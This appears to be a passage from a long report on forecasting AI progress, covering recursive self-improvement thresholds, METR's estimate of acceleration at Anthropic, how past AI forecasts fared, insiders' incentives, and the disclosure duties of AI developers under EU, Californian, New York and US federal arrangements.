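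Code output raises the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, agrees that research output didn't rise as much as the amount of code. He still calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. That is a large assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

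The formula above may understate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When AI makes coding cheap, researchers can run experiments that they would once have skipped. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

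Under this formula, a twelvefold increase in labour with no more compute makes progress 3.9 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under the other formula. The two formulas make different assumptions about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and nobody has measured this well.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much a better model helps to improve the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into a condition that AI companies could check with their own data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. This can happen even if humans still do some of the research. Full automation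 would not guarantee it, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The compute required to reach a given level of performance has fallen to about a third each year, while research staff and experimental compute have both roughly tripled. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the return at 1.

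The effect of algorithms on capability, estimated from the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is about 6.5. This means that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 ECI points.

There is almost no direct evidence for the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They find that a model that is one ECI point better would have to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. The extra effort would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add roughly one more point, and the cycle could repeat.

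They then estimate the actual productivity gain per point from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped programmers at all. If AI had since made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, the gain would be about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point was probably less than 9% and the loop further below the threshold.

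A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9%, each point gained leads to about 0.6 of a point more, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points, including the first. If staff and compute keep growing at the same rate, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop. A doubled pace like the one METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself.

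The October polls don't prove it either. Staff said their productivity had doubled within a few months. If the company's models were improving by about 29 points a year, as dprkay's graph suggests, they gained seven to ten points in three or four months. Productivity would then have risen 7–10% with each point, which is still short of 15%, though Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch's.

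The 15% threshold is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that algorithms improve 3.5-fold or tenfold a year when gains beyond pretraining are counted. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, given OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows the threshold at these rates, with fivefold growth in effort as an arbitrary higher case.

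| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Threshold if effort grows 3x a year | Threshold if effort grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15% per point | 23% per point |
| 3.5x | 13% per point | 20% per point |
| 10x | 7% per point | 11% per point |

If algorithms improved tenfold while effort grew threefold, the 9% estimate would already be above the threshold. Two team members wrote in a note on METR's website (2026) that the calculation is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

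The condition also concerns skills that help to improve algorithms, but AGI requires many others. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, before one in broader abilities, if either happens. Then the ECI might rise very quickly while the expected date for AI that can do a lawyer's or a manager's job might change much less. They also describe how the narrow skills might spread, for instance if AI found a way for models to keep learning after release, an ability current systems lack.

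### How far the loop is from the threshold

Ramez Naam, who doubts that METR's trend applies to real work, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause runaway progress. That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, but less optimistic inputs give a similar result. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of 2–4% per point, which leaves the loop about four to seven times too weak to cause runaway progress.

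A company's spending gives another estimate of the missing elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company spends more on whatever contributes most to its research. They show that the elasticity then equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. This factor reflects how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. To reach the threshold of 0.15, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. If it spends a tenth, the loop is five to ten times too weak, which is Naam's range.

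No company publishes that share, but a chart from OpenAI's September report, reproduced in Willison (2026), helps to estimate it. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. The August rate comes to around $150,000 over a working year. Researchers at leading AI companies usually cost more than that in pay alone, and the company also has to buy computing power for their experiments, so the share was probably well below half.

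The best reply to Naam is that the gap is closing quickly. Daily spending quadrupled in about two months, and Willison guesses that staff got access to the model that became Astra at that time. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If such growth continued, a loop that was five times too weak in the summer could pass the threshold within a year or two. But a share of spending can quadruple only a few times before it reaches 100%, and by then something else, probably chips, would be limiting research.

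Forecasters took such an acceleration seriously before there was much evidence for it. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index isn't an independent measurement.

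Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His dates don't require further acceleration, since a straight line through the two published figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. But the trend will probably slow, because companies automate the easiest work first.

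The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and not helped with the rest, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes it as the point when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. One fast year isn't enough to show that a doubling is sustained, but a company that waited several years to be sure would get very little warning.

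After METR's report, Anthropic promised an analysis of its own pace. According to the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, the analysis would also cover where the company stood against this policy. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the analysis by the end of November.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the ones in OpenAI's definition. "Intern" is a fair name, since the system still needs regular supervision. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

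Outside tests suggest that AI agents are weaker in judgement than in technical skill. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models have come out since. Anthropic reports a more favourable result on judgement: Mythos Preview's choices about what to do next in AI research beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The two results are compatible, because choosing a good next step is easier than carrying a whole project to a worthwhile conclusion.

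### What could slow the loop

METR found nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but this finding is tentative. According to Infobae, METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

Computing power for experiments is the most likely obstacle. Only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments, so METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration leaves open how much experiments contributed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles its R&D compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress doubles, but AI alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46 (2^0.55), a little under half of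 the increase. If Anthropic's acceleration followed this pattern, AI would explain less than half of it rather than 80%.

Crediting AI for the chips too is reasonable as history, since the company bought them because of AI, but it doesn't help a forecaster. Every further doubling of research would need twice as many chips again. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is enough to support one doubling of research a year, with some to spare, but not several.

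A shortage of training compute could also make new algorithms less useful. Some improvements only help in very large training runs, so automated researchers might find good methods that nobody has enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have favoured such methods because they expected to keep building larger models, and could look for other methods if they had to. Chips also need data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

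Diminishing returns are easier to observe. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It clears the low branches quickly, but its speed there is weak evidence of how it will do higher up. METR tested a similar idea with NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR let six AI models start from a recent record and spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about a 4% improvement. The agents added little. The test was hard because contestants had already found the easy improvements, but the leading companies' training code has probably had at least as much attention.

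AI may accelerate research only briefly if it can't improve every part of the process. If it can improve only half, making that half infinitely efficient merely doubles the efficiency of the whole, and progress then slows until AI can improve the rest.

Data could also become an obstacle. Filtering can improve pretraining text only so much, and some researchers believe better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Post-training data is less of a constraint, because AI can help produce it, including the practice problems used in reinforcement learning.

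Companies can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't verify the delay. It accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because the company had disclosed a delay to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A single six-week delay pushes a forecast back by about six weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any forecast.

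Amodei's other measures delay the use of new models in AI research. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. He wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Researchers would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's improvement over it. At 29 points a year, models improve by about one point in 14 days and seven in 90. If each point makes research 4–9% more productive, a 14-day wait slows research by less than a tenth, and a 90-day wait slows it by between a quarter and nearly a half. On these rough figures, the longer wait could cancel much of the current acceleration, and its effect would grow as AI contributed more.

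A pause in development would require every laboratory to comply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. If only one company waits, the expected date of AGI depends mostly on how far the others are behind that company.

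## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether insiders did better

Until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only if its date passes. Elon Musk's prediction of AGI in 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of 2050 can't be proved too late unless AGI arrives before then. A list of failed forecasts compiled today would therefore include only those that were too early, even if they were closer to the truth than all the others.

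Graders can get around this by scoring the same people's other forecasts whose deadlines have already passed. Most of these are about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, or milestones such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and revenue in recent years, while company leaders have more often expected too much.

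### Benchmarks, revenue and mathematics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by the time of the paper. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests. For each, FRI looked up how much probability the experts and the superforecasters had given to what happened.

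| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models drove all four results, so it is fairer to treat them as roughly one piece of evidence, favouring the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the questions were independent.

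Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. For example, experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may simply expect more change in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving fast. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, which is some support for projecting AI progress the same way.

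A less carefully selected group did better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through Twitter or a newsletter, forecast AI progress through the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven too high on a programming test. Their largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

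FRI's standing panel did worse, even though it had more information. Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI passed his figure a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

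Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but even they expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd has argued publicly that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others underestimated progress, but FRI's scoring of its own tournament supports the same conclusion.

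Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same rate of improvement would next take it to 8%, not 6%.

Forecasts about mathematics appear to have missed by much more. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, though mathematicians have not finished checking the solution. The survey's median for HLMI was 12 years earlier than its median for solving such a problem, so respondents expected AI to beat people at every task before it could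 do this. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since people hadn't solved those open problems either, but respondents probably did not have one consistent picture of the future.

Some earlier forecasts were about right, and others expected too much growth. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey about six years later and judged the researchers' overall expectations "just right". An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount would therefore have made some less accurate.

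### AI 2027 and the State of AI Report

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, makes enough dated predictions to grade its overall pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project gives each quantitative prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that progress has kept to the schedule and 0.5 means that it has gone half as fast. Overall, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project later raised this estimate to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%.

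In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to December 2028 at 75%. The project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so in early 2026 it moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Observer (2026) reported that the project had moved its forecast for AGI itself to between 2029 and 2032, but those years roughly match two of the forecasters' medians for full automation of coding.

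The grade depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of one of the project's original projections, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, because seven of them are about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The 65% figure comes from averaging by category, a method chosen to keep computing power from dominating the result.

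Their best guess was that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they had "extremely wide uncertainty" because companies don't publish their compute figures. An undisclosed run could therefore change the forecast's grade, even though the outcome is already in the past.

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2019. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 predictions came true (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Counting the partly right ones as half raises the success rate to 57%. The latest round had only two clear successes out of ten. Predictions about industry did much better than those about geopolitics and investment, and the report says its predictions were wrong about timing more often than direction.

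The State of AI Report's forecasters point out that anyone can get a high score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, so getting 48% of bold predictions right may be respectable. But they grade themselves, sometimes generously. In *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), they mark as correct a prediction that somebody would train a leading language model on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Their evidence is that GPT-4 "reportedly" used about 13 trillion tokens, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The GPT-4 figure was leaked, and it is only 9.3 times Chinchilla's.

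In another case, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. According to a note beside the verdict, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds". They marked the prediction correct, although their stated rule is never to edit one after publishing it. Next year they will have to grade "AGI 2027", which has no definition, so their habit of changing predictions could affect the verdict.

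### How far a good record carries over to AGI

Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to judge both how fast AI is improving on measurable tasks and how far performance on those tasks is from AGI. Benchmark forecasts test only the first judgement.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores may reveal little about accuracy in forecasting when AGI will arrive. The best evidence for this is the survey of 421 people. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They made more ambitious benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, and a correct benchmark forecast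 from either would do little to settle it.

Similarly, in FRI's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Those estimates were not about the date of AGI, but both kinds of forecast are hard to judge from a record on short-term questions.

A poor record on benchmarks still counts against some late dates. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 because they think AI is improving slowly has less reason to expect that date if AI then improves much faster than they predicted. How far the date should move depends on the error. Someone who was two years behind on the current level of AI but right about its speed should move the date two years earlier. Someone who thought AI was improving at half its true speed should halve their estimate of the time remaining. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute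 reported that its panelists had moved in this direction over the previous nine months by raising their expectations of AI's impact.

The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One of its questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the experts' record on the benchmark questions justifies giving them three times the weight, the combined estimate is 7%. Even the experts, who did better on AI, thought AGI by 2030 very unlikely, although many of them may have changed their minds since.

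### What company leaders predicted

The same test is possible for company leaders, because some have made predictions with short deadlines.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code within a year | March 2026 | Disputed at Anthropic, no evidence for the whole industry |
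| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to one grader |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, October 2025 | 10% chance that xAI's Grok 5 is AGI | 2026 | One outcome can't show whether 10% was right |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 if xAI can build enough infrastructure | End of 2026 | Open |
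| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) count Amodei's 90% prediction as a miss. The ledger is also the source for the verdicts on Altman and on Musk's 2025 date, and Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) is the source for Musk's 10% estimate. Neither site is an authority, but the 2025 deadlines passed with no sign that the predicted events had happened.

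AI Forecast Ledger counts one of its five predictions as correct, but this is weak evidence about insiders in general because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. The correct one came from an outsider, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet that AI would win IMO gold by 2025. One of the four misses is Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The site counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. But the number of radiologists doesn't measure how well computers read scans, which is what Hinton's prediction was about.

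Amodei's prediction about code has a similar ambiguity. It failed badly if he meant all code written everywhere, but he may have been less than a year too early if he meant code at Anthropic. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, though he has a commercial interest in the claim and wasn't reporting a measurement. The answer also depends on what counts as AI-written code. Redwood Research judged the prediction by the code committed to Anthropic's relevant repositories, which leaves out AI-drafted code that programmers discard.

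Despite these examples, Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He also finds that when they predicted something in six months, anyone who allowed six to 18 months, or one to three times as long, would have done quite well.

*AI 2027* did at least as well by this measure. Progress at 65–90% of its predicted pace makes each wait 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as predicted. Outsiders wrote it, though one of them, Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Being an insider therefore doesn't seem necessary for making good forecasts.

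Applying Todd's rule to AGI gives a wide range. Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If forecasts several years out are off by the same factor as forecasts six months out, his adjusted median could be anywhere from 2030 to about 2040. Nobody has shown that they are, and longer forecasts could easily be off by a larger factor.

### What insiders know and what they have to gain

The best argument for believing insiders is that they see models and plans that nobody else does. This should help them most in forecasting the next few months, because the unreleased models METR studied at Anthropic were only weeks or a couple of months ahead of the public ones. Someone who has used the next model can predict its benchmark scores better than an outsider can, but not whether companies everywhere will change how they write software. Amodei's forecast was for only three to six months ahead,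 when private evidence should have been most useful, but it still didn't come true in time, probably because adoption depends on many people outside Anthropic.

Insiders can also know things that matter for longer-run forecasts, such as whether their researchers are running out of ideas. Outsiders have no good substitute for that knowledge. But it is hard to separate what leaders have seen from what they want investors, employees and customers to believe.

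AI companies need enormous sums of money, and a chief executive who expects AGI soon can offer investors a larger return than one who expects it in 2050. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during METR's review, according to ETV Bharat. The planned sale gives buyers a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, most of which Anthropic had removed, but it doesn't make the company's claims false.

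A declaration of AGI also had contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their original agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when it had arrived. In October 2025, the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration, which made it harder for OpenAI to gain from an unsupported claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still had a financial reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft to want a late one.

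The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of insiders. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and journalists are more likely to quote an engineer who expects it next year than one who expects it in 20 years. Employees with doubts have little reason to give interviews. The ledger focuses on well-publicized predictions, which skews insiders' track record in the same way. Insiders in general may be less optimistic and more accurate than the ones people remember.

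Leaders face few consequences for wrong forecasts. After his forecast about code missed its deadline, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Two months before the end of that period, OpenAI's agents could complete only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. Research differs from ordinary software engineering, and other companies may be further along, but the deadline looks hard to meet.

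Critics have incentives too. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and says there will be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Several of the 17 were predictions that something would not happen, and FRI found that predicting no change beats individual forecasters. He did worse on an unusual development, AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to forecast it correctly, in July 2025, and Todd reports that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

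Financial motives don't always lead a company to exaggerate. METR thought Anthropic's August Risk Report understated the company's acceleration. A company may want to sound close to AGI when raising money and further away when explaining why its models are safe, so it matters which document a claim comes from.

### Who was surprised in November 2026

METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled surprised people who had studied the question closely. Even the team that made the estimate was surprised, although METR had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking that kind of acceleration.

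As thezvi points out, the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and outsiders had some evidence too. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four public measures, though it attributed them to reasoning models rather than AI-assisted research. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had published his estimate from code output.

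But outsiders had good reasons to discount the companies' claims. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took longer with AI than without it and greatly overestimated how much it helped them. Anthropic's staff reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, and then that Mythos had quadrupled it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the fourfold figure because the survey was informal and enthusiastic users were more likely to answer. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true increase at about 1.6 times.

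The formula for software progress based on Greenblatt's model allows a rough comparison of these figures with METR's result. With no extra compute, making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3, and making them four times as productive speeds it up by a factor of 2.1. METR's figures imply that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to a productivity gain of around 2.5 times. That is about midway between what the staff claimed and what a careful sceptic believed. The comparison is a little unfair to Greenblatt, because he made his estimate in the spring and Anthropic built better models before METR finished its work in October.

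In April, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that if he came to believe the fourfold claim, his median for the automated coder might move from four years away to 1.3, or from the spring of 2030 to the summer of 2027. Learning how much AI helped Anthropic's staff, a private fact he had got partly wrong, could therefore change an informed outsider's forecast by almost three years.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters, who also thought the pace of AI progress was unlikely to triple by 2029. By November 2026, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had already tripled, but it based that estimate on benchmark scores, while the earlier question was about effective compute.

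*AI 2027* came closer. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, its authors judged this prediction to be behind schedule because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in 2025. thezvi thinks METR's November finding shows that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. That reading probably credits AI with all of the acceleration. If AI's share is 80%, the October figure of 1.7 is about on schedule.

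## What developers must disclose, and to whom

AI companies already have many of the numbers that would improve a forecast. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require them to disclose some information, but the rules are meant to prevent harm, so they help forecasters mostly by accident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with several of these laws, covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but does not include the pace of model improvement among its risk categories.

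### What the laws require

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, less than half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of training compute, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary of the training data but not the compute figure.

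Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including how they use the model to develop other models. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far, and may express this as a probability distribution. Outsiders are trying to make similar forecasts, but they can't see the unreleased models and get at most a summary of what developers report.

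California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may remove trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They don't have to publish training compute, but OpenAI publishes its framework under this law, so it has presumably started at least one run above 10^26. This is consistent with the rough estimate of 1.8 × 10^26 for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

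SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could comply without giving any benchmark scores. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a serious incident.

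The federal arrangements are voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government review certain frontier models before release if their developers agree. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its terms, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and send the results to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. An auditor could therefore see the information a forecaster needs and report it only to the company's directors.

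| Arrangement | Who receives information | Does it cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, with summaries for the public | Mostly not, because the duties attach to models placed on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Public and the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public and a state office | Largely as in California |
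| Federal review (June 2026) | Federal government, if the developer agrees | Before release, but the review is for models on their way to release |
| White House accord | Outside auditor and a board committee | Yes, because the controls start during training |

The next table shows who gets each of the four facts that matter most to a forecast. It includes METR's autumn study of Anthropic and the figures companies have chosen to publish.

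| Fact | Public | Regulator | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No general duty to publish | EU AI Office, on request | METR, at Anthropic |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI and Microsoft, by choice | No specific duty to report it | Not disclosed |
| Scores of unreleased models | Some of Anthropic's, through METR | No specific duty to report them | METR, at Anthropic |
| Use of AI in research | Companies' own selected figures | EU AI Office, as a description | METR, at Anthropic |

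Pretraining loss, the error that OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, is the measurement that disclosure laws cover least. The public knows more about it than about most companies' training compute only because two companies chose to publish it, and either could stop.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. These evaluators could in principle fill in most of the table's last column.

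CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under Anthropic's programme, six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

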